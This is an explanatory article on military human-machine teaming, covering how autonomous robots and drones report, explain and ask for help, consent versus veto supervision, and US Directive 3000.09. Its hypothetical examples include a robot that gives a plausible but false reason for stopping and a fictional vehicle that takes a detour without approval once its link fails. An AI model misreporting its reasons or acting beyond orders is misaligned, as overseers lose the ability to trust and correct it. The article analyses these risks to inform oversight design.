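# Military robots that report their actions and ask for help: what human-machine teaming requires and what is still missing

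## What it means for a military machine to report and to ask

In human-machine teaming, people and machines with some autonomy work on a shared task and adjust to each other's actions. Armed forces use the term for drone crews, soldiers who work with ground robots, and pilots who fly alongside uncrewed aircraft. Many researchers hold that teaming works only if the machine reports what it did, explains why, and asks someone when it meets a situation that nobody planned for. Others doubt that machines can do this, or that people in a war have time to listen.

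*What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that soldiers and scholars use the word "team" too loosely, for almost any pairing of person and machine. In one of its examples, a drone's software picks out targets in the video while a human operator flies the drone and passes the location to the artillery. The British defence ministry's description of teaming would cover this case, yet the drone has no part in dividing up the work and no model of what its operator is trying to do. The study prefers a continuum from tool to teammate, with the far end reserved for machines that share a person's grasp of the situation and communicate in both directions. Human teams set a high standard. In the best small units, according to RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army, soldiers can recognise one another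 in the dark by silhouette and gait.

### The machines, and what armed forces want from them

The ground machines are supply trucks, scout vehicles and robots that carry away the wounded. The aircraft range from small drones to "loyal wingmen", uncrewed aircraft that fly with a crewed fighter and work alongside its pilot. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes what the US services hoped to gain. The Army wanted convoys in which soldiers ride only in the lead truck and driverless trucks follow; RAND had earlier estimated that this would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk. The Air Force's Skyborg programme sought cheap drones that would carry sensors into danger ahead of the fighters while the pilots stayed back. Rickli and colleagues record that in October 2023 a Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie flew beside crewed aircraft with onboard software doing all the flying.

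Losses drive much of the demand for military robots. Ukraine was reportedly losing more than 10,000 drones a month in 2023, a rate that favours cheap machines in large numbers, and commanders would rather send a robot than a person into the most dangerous places. Rickli and colleagues add that autonomous machines keep working when jamming cuts the radio link, can speed up operations, and need less of their operator's attention, which matters when one person is in charge of many. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a headquarters for such machines in September 2026, the country's twelfth combatant command. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

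Some of these hopes conflict with the idea of a machine that asks for help. If armed forces want autonomy because radio links fail, the machine will often need help in places where it cannot call for any. If they want autonomy because operators already have too much to watch, every question takes up some of the attention it was meant to save.

### Remote control, supervision and autonomy

Under remote control, an operator watches a video feed and steers the machine by joystick or screen, so the machine has little to report that the operator did not just tell it to do. Under full autonomy, the machine carries out its task without further instruction once someone has started it. Supervision covers the wide range between these two. A person sets the task, the machine works out how to do it, and the person keeps some power over what happens next.

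That power takes one of two forms, consent or veto. Under consent, the machine proposes an action and waits until a person approves it. Under veto, it announces the action and goes ahead unless a person stops it. Military writers often call the human "in the loop" under consent and "on the loop" under veto. The two can look much alike when the operator is attentive and the radio works, but if nobody answers, the machine goes ahead only under veto.

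The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), roughly distinguishes between consent and veto. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, which is close to consent. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but operators can end the engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which amounts to a veto. The match is imperfect because the semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" munitions, whose operator consents only once, at launch. Neither category covers an unarmed scout, which has no targets to engage, though someone must still decide whether it needs approval before it moves.

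Engineering alone does not determine whether a machine needs an operator's consent to act or only gives the operator a veto. Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", and they can run the whole mission cycle by themselves. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still make the final call on whether to strike. An order could switch the same hardware between veto and consent from one day to the next. The terms are not settled either, and in 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

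### A blocked bridge

A platoon might send an unarmed reconnaissance robot across a bridge to look at a village on the far side of a river. When the robot reaches the bridge, four parked vehicles and a dozen people fill the roadway. They may be refugees, traders or a checkpoint, and the robot's software has no categories to distinguish them. The robot's map shows a ford two kilometres upstream.

A report states what the machine did, is doing or will do. For example, a robot approaching a bridge might report: "Stopped 50 metres short of the bridge at 14:10. Four vehicles and about twelve people on the roadway. Holding position." An explanation gives the reason: "Stopped because the gap between the vehicles is too narrow." In a request for input, the robot asks a person a question before continuing its task: "Bridge impassable. The ford adds 25 minutes and crosses open ground. Wait, take the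 ford or come back? If there is no answer by 14:20, the robot will return to its last checkpoint."

The platoon can compare the report with the robot's camera feed and position, but the explanation is harder to check. Suppose the robot stopped because low sun had blinded one of its sensors, but its software, when required to give a reason, cited the narrow gap because it was plausible. The explanation would be false even though everything in the report was true. A sergeant who believed the explanation would send the robot forward as soon as the cars moved, with the sensor still blinded.

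The request ends with a fallback action, which the machine takes if no answer comes. Going back is cautious, but the platoon would lose its view of the village. Staying put leaves the robot beside a crowd. If the fallback were to take the ford, the platoon could veto the crossing but the robot would no longer need its consent, even if the message were called a request.

### Machine surprise and operator surprise

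The crowd on the bridge is a machine surprise, meaning a situation outside what the machine's training or plan covered. It is a surprise even if the machine doesn't detect it; a robot whose software mistook the people for bushes would roll on without asking for help. Konaev and colleagues cite the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that its software recognised pedestrians accurately in simulation but did poorly with people who behaved unexpectedly, such as someone walking beside a bicycle. The Department of Defense lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of weapon failure, along with jamming, coding errors and faulty interaction between people and machines.

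An operator surprise is behaviour that the supervisor did not expect, whether or not it is an error. Suppose the robot detects the crowd from a kilometre away and turns for the ford at once, as its orders allow. The sergeant sees a dot on the map leave the road. The turn could be a sensible detour, a fault or the work of an enemy who has taken over the controls, so the sergeant may well order a halt. The robot had nothing to ask, but a one-line report before the turn would have been enough to prevent the surprise.

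In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) imagine a supply vehicle that joins an infantry platoon and keeps following the sergeant. The soldiers could easily conclude that it has bonded with the sergeant and start to treat it like the platoon's dog. The cause is a quirk in the reward function, the score by which the software learned. This function gives extra weight to familiar data when the vehicle picks a beacon to follow.

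A machine should therefore ask a question when it encounters something unexpected, and report when something would surprise its operator. Equipment that handles one case may not handle the other. A detector of unfamiliar scenes, for example, would never flag the vehicle that trails the sergeant, because the vehicle's software recognizes the sergeant more readily than anything else around. To determine when to report, a machine needs some estimate of what its operator expects.

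### The steps of a useful request

For the question at the bridge to do any good, several things have to happen in order.

1. The robot notices the problem. Its software must register that the roadway is full and that the planned route no longer works.
2. It judges that help is worth its cost. Waiting takes time, a radio signal can give away a position, and an operator who gets a question about every parked car will stop reading them.
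3. It puts a question that the person can answer. "Path cost above threshold, advise" gives the sergeant nothing to work with; a picture and a few options with their times and dangers might.
4. It receives the answer. The link has to work in both directions, and someone has to be free, understand the scene and reply before the deadline.
5. It acts on the answer. "Take the ford if the water is low" is no use to a robot that cannot gauge depth, and an approval may be out of date by the time it arrives.

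A request fails if any step fails, however well the others go. A well-framed question is useless if the radio is dead. Even when each step is likely to succeed, the request as a whole is much less likely to. If every step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the rest, the request would succeed about 59 times in 100.

Hepworth and colleagues describe a similar case in a fictional story. A commander sends an uncrewed vehicle along a partly covered track to take an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above set limits, and must notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 percent to the journey time, so it sends a short report and carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the way. The detour would add 7 percent,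 so the vehicle messages the commander, but the message fails to get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander's approval arrives when it is already partway round.

The 5 percent rule is useful because the vehicle does not have to judge whether a question is worth asking. However, the order does not specify whether the vehicle should wait for a reply. Once the link fails, the commander can neither consent nor veto, and the fallback alone determines what the vehicle does. Hepworth and colleagues count the detour as sound initiative within the commander's intent. But the approval did not change what the vehicle did, and in the fictional scenario the detour leads to the hospital. If it had led into a minefield, the same conduct would look like exceeding orders.

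Differences in speed add to the problem. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) models the person and the machine as running separate cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different rates, and locates a critical part of team failures in the interaction between those cycles. At the bridge, the robot might update its picture several times a second while the sergeant glances at the screen once a minute. By the time the sergeant answers a question from the robot, the answer may no longer fit the scene.

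### Four views

According to the teammate view, machines must learn to report, explain and ask much as a good soldier does, and until they can, they are advanced tools and armed forces should call them that.

The handler view places more responsibility on the person. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes that people start by treating opaque autonomous systems somewhat as handlers treat dogs, with the handler answerable for what happens. Wood hopes the relationship will eventually become a collaboration.

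The speed view holds that a machine loses the advantage an army bought it for if it has to wait for a person. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, describes a revised US targeting doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and allows that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Hepworth and colleagues take a similar position, wanting commanders to state purpose and limits in advance and leave the execution to the machine.

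The control view holds that a machine must always get an answer from a human before certain acts. This requirement is usually called "meaningful human control", a phrase Hepworth and colleagues reject as too confining. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing current practice and the doctrine concerns the future, but the two statements are in tension.

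Much of this disagreement depends on factual questions: whether reports and explanations help people decide, whether a machine's account of itself is true, whether it can detect when a situation is unexpected, when it should ask, and whether anyone can answer well and in time. The teammate view needs favourable answers to nearly all of them. The handler view can accept a machine that misstates its reasons, as long as its behaviour is regular enough for people to learn. A machine that acts without waiting for a person has the greatest need to detect when it cannot handle a situation, because nobody else may catch the mistake. The control view is hard to sustain if the person who must answer has ten seconds and poor information about the situation.

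## The view that machines must become teammates

The teammate view holds that when two parties depend on each other's work, each has to know what the other is doing, count on what it will do next, and be able to change its course. Soldiers in a platoon manage this mostly through habit and talk. A robot that picks its own route can end up somewhere its teammates did not expect, for reasons they do not know. So the better a machine gets at working alone, the more it has to tell the people whose plans depend on it.

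### Ten challenges

The best-known statement of the view is a 2004 essay by Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. The five researchers began with what members of a human team owe one another. They called it the Basic Compact: a mostly unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, to keep up the common knowledge that the work relies on, and to warn the others before dropping out. To join such a compact, a machine would have to:

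1. accept the compact, and signal when it cannot play its part;
2. model what the other members intend and how they are getting on;
3. be predictable to them, as they are to it;
4. take direction;
5. make its own status and intentions obvious;
6. read the others' signals of status and intention;
7. negotiate over goals when the situation changes;
8. plan together with people instead of handing them a finished plan;
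9. help to manage the team's attention;
10. help to keep down the cost of coordinating.

The fifth challenge, signalling one's own state, came from studies of airline cockpits, which found that experienced pilots wondered what the flight-management computer was doing, why, and what it would do next. Klein and colleagues therefore rejected the common advice that good automation should go unnoticed. A machine that people supervise has to show its targets, its limits and its next action.

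Attention, the ninth, is harder, because a machine that shows everything is nearly as unhelpful as one that shows nothing. Klein and colleagues' example is an autopilot that compensates for ice building up on a wing. It does this well but gives the crew no sign of it until it can no longer compensate, and then it hands them an aircraft that is nearly out of control. Something similar happened to a China Airlines 747 over the Pacific in 1985. One engine lost power, and the autopilot held the wings roughly level with more and more control input while the aircraft slowed. When the captain disconnected it, the 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. A good first officer would have told the captain much earlier how much correction the aircraft needed.

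Predictability, the third, is harder to achieve when a machine adapts to circumstances or to its operator's habits, as the essay acknowledged. The scout robot that turns for the ford from a kilometre away is more capable than one that drives up to the crowd and stops, but its unexpected turn alarms the sergeant.

Directability, the fourth, means that people can change what the machine does during a task without rewriting its software. Bradshaw's field had worked on "policies" for this purpose. These are rules an operator can switch on or off during the task, such as a ban on crossing open ground before dark.

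The second, sixth, seventh and ninth of the ten challenges require the machine to have some picture of a teammate's intentions or workload. Without one, a robot can send accurate status reports at the wrong time. Klein and colleagues did not think that any automation then existing or in sight could enter fully into the compact. The aviation record they cite shows that a machine's silence is dangerous when a person must suddenly take over, but it does not show that more reporting would have led to better results.

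### Observability, predictability and directability

The ten challenges are too many, and too loosely worded, for an engineer to design from. *Coactive Design* (2014), by Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, reduces them to three requirements. Observability means that a team member shows the others the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the task and surroundings. Predictability means that its actions are regular enough for the others to rely on when they plan their own. Directability means that it can take direction from the others and give it.

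The method breaks a task into steps, notes who could do each step and who could help, and works out from that what each party must be able to see, expect and change. One step at the bridge is to judge whether the robot can get through. The robot can measure the gap between the vehicles, but it cannot tell refugees from a checkpoint. The sergeant probably can, from a picture. That division of ability yields the requirements:

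- The robot must send an image and the width of the gap soon after it halts (observability).
- It must hold for a known time and then do a known thing (predictability).
- The sergeant must be able to extend the wait, draw another route or call the robot back (directability).

An engineer can test each of these, but cannot test "the robot shall be a good teammate" or "the robot shall have a high level of autonomy".

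A machine may meet one requirement and fail the others. A supply truck that always takes the same track at the same speed is predictable even if it never sends a message. A robot that streams every sensor reading to a screen is observable in a sense, but may still do something that nobody watching expected. The requirements can also partly substitute for one another, because a machine that behaves more regularly has less to report.

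### Three levels of transparency

Observability does not specify what the machine should show. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed an answer in 2014, in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. They used the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. They asked what a machine would have to display to support each stage.

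**Level 1** covers the machine's current state, action, goal and plan. At the bridge, the sergeant would see that the robot has halted, that its goal is still to reach the village, and that it plans to wait ten minutes and then turn back. This report shows what will happen if nobody intervenes, but gives no reason to intervene.

**Level 2** adds the machine's reasoning, which covers the constraints it considered and how it weighed them. The display might show that the gap is 1.2 metres wide and the robot needs 1.5, and that it ranks the ford below waiting because it has orders to avoid open ground. If the sergeant knows that another section has occupied the hill above the ford since the robot got its orders, the sergeant can correct the robot's outdated premise that the open ground is dangerous. From Level 1 alone, the sergeant might never have realised that the robot had considered the ford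 and rejected it based on old information.

**Level 3** adds the projected outcome and its uncertainty. The robot estimates that the ford route would get it to the village at 14:45, with a 70 percent chance of getting across. Its depth figure comes from a map survey made in a dry month. The sergeant can weigh the risk of the crossing against the value of seeing the village before dark, and allow for yesterday's rain.

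The case for explanation is strongest at the second level, because the machine and the sergeant each have information the other lacks, and a bare report does not combine it. But each level is harder to check than the one before. The sergeant can check the first against the camera feed. The second can be false without anyone noticing, as when the robot gives a narrow gap as its reason but low sun has blinded its sensor. A 70 percent estimate is useful only if the machine is calibrated, so that it gets across on about seven of every ten occasions when it gives that figure. More levels also give operators more to read, and experiments are needed to show whether operators decide better with them.

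In 2018 Chen and colleagues revised the model so that information flows in both directions. The machine also needs to know the operator's goals, workload and plans, which brings back the requirements from the 2004 list that a display cannot meet.

### Teammates or tools

Armed forces adopted the language of teaming faster than machines gained the abilities it implies. In 2019 the Defense Department's basic research office held a workshop on the future of human-machine teaming. In the workshop report, John Laird, Charan Ranganath and Samuel Gershman judged that machines at the time were tools that people used, and they set out the research that might turn them into teammates.

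The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reached a similar view. The Air Force Research Laboratory supported the study, and Endsley chaired the committee. In her preface, she calls AI a proposed "force multiplier" and argues that it has to work as part of a distributed team, because operations with grave consequences need effective human oversight. The committee found AI brittle outside the conditions of its training, limited in perception, prone to hidden bias and lacking a model of cause and effect. It concluded that people would have to manage such systems carefully in complex and novel situations for the foreseeable future.

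The committee still thought the team was a useful model for design, since the person and the AI depend on each other's work whether or not the AI counts as a teammate. It did not take the word "team" to imply equal ability or shared responsibility, and it held that people should be in charge, for ethical and practical reasons. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, disputes that the team is a useful model. He argues that designers who aim for a teammate end up imitating people, when they could be building better tools that leave the user in command.

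Part of the 2019 judgement is out of date. Wording a message was a real obstacle then, but language models can now turn a robot's internal state into fluent English. Fluent messages can still be false or badly timed, though, and few combat robots in the field are yet autonomous enough to have something to explain. In *Defining Autonomy*, written after June 2026, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. They consider Russia's V2U the closest. In Ukraine, the teammates who signal, predict and direct one another during a typical strike with a single first-person-view drone are all human. The strike still takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares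 the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage.

### From principles to written requirements

If armed forces are to buy machines as teammates, someone has to specify what a teammate must do. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 such requirements from 14 sources, including standards from NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the International Organization for Standardization, and sorts them into six categories with 21 subcategories. In a test on 448 requirements from 19 other sources, 412 (92 percent) fit the taxonomy.

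Two of the six categories closely match the difference between a report and a request. *Information sharing and awareness* covers status data that the robot provides without prompting any particular action. *Communication and decision support* covers messages meant to shape what the person does next. Mavridou and colleagues give the example of a decision aid that suggests actions, explains its reasoning and notifies the person when it has too little data to recommend anything. The engineering literature therefore already includes a requirement for machines to report when they don't have enough information. The other categories deal with control and coordination, safety, performance monitoring, and the basic abilities and authority of each side. Under safety, a robot that fails takes a fallback action, either entering a safe mode or alerting someone. Under monitoring, the machine also checks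 the person for problems such as fatigue.

Mavridou and colleagues based their taxonomy on NASA's human-system standard. They also considered a guide to human-machine teaming from MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, but its requirements for themes such as observability, calibrated trust and common ground were intentionally generic, while NASA's were specific. They left out work that dealt only with shared goals and joint intentions among software agents. The resulting taxonomy covers the part of teamwork that an engineer can specify, which is much less than the Basic Compact covers. Even the boundaries of that part are unclear. The two researchers who extracted the requirements initially agreed 87 percent of the time, and they differed mainly over which statements were about teamwork at all. The sources are also largely civilian, and a standard for a factory or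 a spacecraft does not need to account for an enemy who listens for radio signals.

In their 2026 paper on meaningful human command, Hepworth and colleagues argue that "control" presumes a machine with little autonomy and a superior who manages every detail. They would instead extend mission command to machines. Mission command, which has roots in the Prussian army, is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them work out how. The commander sets the intent, assigns roles, lays down rules and limits, and then monitors progress. Hepworth and colleagues assess which principles of mission command a machine can satisfy. For several, their answer is "Yes and No", depending on the machine's functions and its role beside the people in the unit.

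Mission command puts duties on both commander and subordinate. In the Australian doctrine that the paper follows, the commander must ensure that everyone understands the problem, and trust depends on competence at the task. If a sergeant gives a robot only the bridge as a destination, the robot has no basis for choosing between waiting and using the ford. War also breaks up teams. Hepworth and colleagues point out that a team leader may die, or that a subordinate may lose touch with the team's purpose. A robot that can answer to only one operator is useless once that operator is lost, but one that understands the commander's intent could in principle carry on and report to whoever takes over.

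The story of the vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery shows how this might work: the vehicle uses the commander's limits on exposure and delay to decide when to send a message. The story illustrates the concept but doesn't test it, since the writers chose what the vehicle would notice. It also demands less of the machine than it seems to, and by the teammate view's own standard the vehicle is a tool with good instructions. Someone had turned the commander's intent into numbers before the vehicle set off, and a fairly simple program can compare a delay with a threshold. A human driver who knew only that the casualty was losing blood would have worked out unaided which delays were worth reporting.

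### A duty to stop or ask in US weapons policy

US policy has contained a narrow version of the demand since Directive 3000.09 of 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's guidelines aimed to reduce failures that "could lead to unintended engagements". Among other things, the directive required development and testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon would complete its engagements in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that could not do so had to terminate the engagement or "seek" more operator input before continuing.

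The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version, extended the limits on an engagement from time alone to include geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A weapon that cannot keep within these limits must now end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". Read literally, the 2012 wording allowed a weapon to request input, receive no reply and continue. Under the 2023 wording, a weapon that receives no reply must stop, which makes this supervision by consent, with termination as the fallback. Breaking Defense described the 2023 rewrite as imposing no major new limits on autonomous weapons, which is fair of the document as a whole but overlooks the change in this clause.

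The clause applies when an engagement is under way and the weapon cannot complete it within limits that follow from what the commander and operator intended. Suppose the robot at the bridge carried a gun and had orders to destroy a particular armoured vehicle in the village between 14:00 and 14:30. If 14:30 passes with the vehicle still intact, the robot must break off or get a new instruction. But if it mistakes a trader's lorry for its target at 14:12, it is on time and in the right place, and its software detects no reason it cannot complete the engagement. The clause arguably covers this case too, since hitting the wrong vehicle is never consistent with the operator's intentions, but the robot would ask only if it had detected the mistake. The clause depends on the weapon being able to recognise failure, and does not require it to ask merely because a scene is unfamiliar.

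It leaves out a good deal else that the teammate view asks for:

- Unarmed platforms fall outside the directive altogether, so the real scout at the bridge has no duty under it to stop or to ask.
- A weapon that never asks anything complies, as long as it breaks off. For a munition with a poor radio link, that is much the cheaper design.
- The clause does not specify what the operator must see, how long the weapon should wait, or what counts as an adequate answer.
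- The machine does not have to explain itself. The directive calls for technologies that are "explainable by relevant personnel", which puts the explaining on people.

Other provisions partly address this. The interface must give transparent feedback on the system's status and clearly indicate which actions fall to the operator and which to the system. That is close to Level 1 of Chen's model. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive reproduces, call for systems able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". These principles apply to the department's AI generally, so they would cover the unarmed scout, but they do not mention asking for help.

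The first directive, from 2012, barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting new targets by itself if it lost communications. The 2023 version omits this protection. A weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when the link drops would now count as autonomous, and would generally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. These officials must verify before development that the design meets the stop-or-ask requirement, but the list of checks before fielding does not repeat it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

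### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as pending on 24 July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text since, though it may have finished one without releasing it. The 2023 wording is therefore the latest available, and nobody outside the department can say with confidence whether the update will keep the stop-or-ask clause.

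The memorandum's definitions of controllability and robustness do not rule out the old clause, and an update could keep it word for word. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. A weapon that people can watch and switch off meets that definition even if it never asks them anything, so a veto would be enough. The memorandum also asks for robustness, meaning that a system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A developer could take that as a reason to build machines that keep operating when something unexpected happens.

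The few public statements about the revision reveal little. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth asking what the update would include and had received no reply. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not support this claim, since it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input. Political pressure has also favoured fewer restraints. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. It also describes the coercive steps the department took in February and March against the AI company Anthropic, which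 had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

Most outside proposals concern which systems the directive covers. CSIS wants it to cover the software that assigns targets to a whole force of drones, because targets are increasingly chosen there. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Either change could bring many more systems under the directive, but would not by itself make a machine ask for help when it meets something it does not recognise.

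A written duty also needs people to enforce it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, which are guidance and less binding than a directive. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the division that helps teach these tenets across the department had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

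## The view that a human handler must know the machine's limits

The stop-or-ask clause in Directive 3000.09 helps only if the weapon can detect that it is failing. In the handler view, that knowledge comes from a person who has watched the machine work many times, knows where it tends to go wrong, and uses this experience to decide where to send it and when to step in.

The false explanation at the bridge shows why this view is appealing. The software cited a narrow gap, although low sun had blinded a sensor. A sergeant who had seen the same robot halt on empty roads on three other evenings, always facing west, would suspect the sun. Because the sergeant learned this by watching the robot, an error in the robot's account cannot undermine it. The sergeant also needs no radio to use this knowledge, since it can be applied before the robot leaves, for instance by sending the robot out in the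 morning. A request for input comes only once the robot is in difficulty.

### Trust in a machine that nobody can see into

Wood, whose comparison with dog handlers gives this view its name, starts by asking what people mean when they say they trust a machine. Drawing on the researchers Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, he answers that they may mean it is capable (it can do the task), reliable (it does the task every time and in varied conditions), ethical or sincere. Malle and Ullman call trust in capability and reliability performance trust, and trust in ethics and sincerity moral trust. People mostly look for performance in machines, but for both performance and moral qualities in each other.

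These kinds of trust can conflict. Software that guides a weapon into an enemy vehicle every time, even when civilians are nearby, strikes more reliably than software that holds back to spare them, but it is less ethical. Wood concludes that no single score can rank the two. Trust also depends on the mission. An army fighting another army might trust a highly lethal drone that a peacekeeping force would not.

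He argues that most of this trust does not depend on transparency. If a targeting system passes every test in a wide range of conditions, the tests show that it is capable, even if nobody can trace how it reaches its outputs. Each further success is a reason to call it reliable. If it always holds back when the target is unclear, people might even call it ethical, though he admits that the word is awkward for a machine. Soldiers trust one another without seeing into one another's minds. He assumes that a weapon is predictable enough to comply with the laws of war, so he is not excusing one that behaves erratically.

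Explanations matter less on this account than on the teammate view, because they help only someone who already trusts both the system and the explanation. Wood suspects that a wrong explanation does more damage than none, because without one it is clear that the person has to judge. He leaves open whether explanations would help a handler who knows the machine well. They might help the handler predict it better, or they might lead the handler to ignore a sound instinct, and he says that only research on working teams can settle which.

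### The working dog

Other writers have compared military AI to child soldiers or to centaurs, the half-human, half-horse creatures of myth. Wood finds children too unpredictable for a fair comparison, and objects that a centaur is a single creature, whereas the machine runs by itself. A dog is a better comparison because it acts apart from its handler, for reasons nobody can inspect, and can be trained to do complicated tasks dependably, though it sometimes disobeys. Training also shapes how a dog does a task. A hunting retriever that hears "fetch" runs through whatever is in the way, while a guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe.

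Wood wants handlers to start work long before the machine goes to war. They would be present while engineers train the system, so that they see the data, the mistakes and the corrections, and they would try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order a task, but the handler would judge whether using the machine for it is lawful and safe, and would halt the strike if not. Afterwards the handler would help technicians trace faults and have a say in any retraining. This would also make responsibility clear, because the handler would answer for what the machine does, much as a dog's handler answers for taking off the muzzle.

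Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs fails in several places. A fault in networked software can spread to a whole fleet, while a dog's mistake affects only that dog. Dogs err out of momentary fear or frenzy, but software errs because of bad or poisoned data, programming mistakes or enemy jamming. A software error therefore more often points to a defect that will recur, and the handler has to watch for different signs. Soldiers may also dismiss a machine's show of sincerity as programming, whereas a dog can be sincere.

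Handlers' attachment to their robots is a problem too. Wood cites a 2009 news report about one bomb-disposal soldier who came to a repair shop in tears with a broken robot called Scooby-Doo, and another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Armies buy robots partly so that robots are lost instead of people. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software and loading it into a vehicle before each mission, so that the handler keeps the same partner if the vehicle is lost.

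Wood concedes in a footnote that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but are not always good at predicting them. Wood also accepts that prediction takes some technical knowledge as well as familiarity. A handler could therefore grow more confident in a machine over time without getting better at predicting when it will fail.

He still wants handlers to come to treat these machines as collaborators. It is risky, perhaps negligent, to think of an opaque system as a hammer, because people expect a hammer to do nothing by itself. Whether the machine really is an agent does not matter to him, as long as the handler treats it as one and stays in charge. "Collaborator" here describes the handler's attitude, and the machine has to do far less than it would under the compact Klein and colleagues proposed in 2004.

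### Machines as tools

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007) that the word "teammate" misleads people. Members of a human team share goals, put the group's needs before their own, and understand what the others know and want. A robot has no self whose needs it could put second, and it doesn't understand other minds as humans do, so people who expect a teammate are likely to end up distrusting it. Groom and Nass wanted designers to build robots that complement people instead of copying them.

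Shneiderman's *Human-Centered AI* (2022) adds that more automation need not mean less human control. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer chooses the picture and presses the button. Shneiderman prefers control panels and flight recorders to machines that talk like colleagues. At the bridge, such a design would show the sergeant the width of the gap and the state of each sensor instead of an explanation beginning "I stopped because". If the software registered the glare, a warning light for that sensor would have revealed the problem, which the explanation left out. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), whom Wood cites as critics, object to "collaboration" because it suggests partners of similar standing. People always set a machine's goals, even when it chooses how to pursue them.

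Both the tool view and the handler view leave a person responsible, but they differ over which mistake is more likely. Wood fears that soldiers who think of a robot as a tool will expect it to be as predictable as a hammer, while Groom and Nass fear that those who think of it as a comrade will trust it to use human judgement. The bomb-disposal stories support the second fear, since soldiers became attached to robots that were often much simpler than today's. Changing what soldiers call the robots might not help much, because attachment seems to come from working closely with a machine, and handlers would do that more than anyone.

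### The test pilot's wrong turn

*A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) is one of the few first-hand accounts of this work. Greg Search was the first US Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the service's version of the loyal wingman. He writes that a single keystroke turned him from a pilot into "something like a dog handler". On the first live flight of one of these aircraft with the programme's autonomy software, the software had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside a marked area and work out which way to turn to stay there. The aircraft made an inappropriate turn. Search commanded it onto a heading the team had planned beforehand, to lower the risk of another unexpected turn and a mid-air collision.

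The correction required a working link, a safe heading prepared in advance, and someone who knew what the aircraft should have been doing. The aircraft did not have to explain its behavior. The test team also had an expert on call, which a combat unit will not have.

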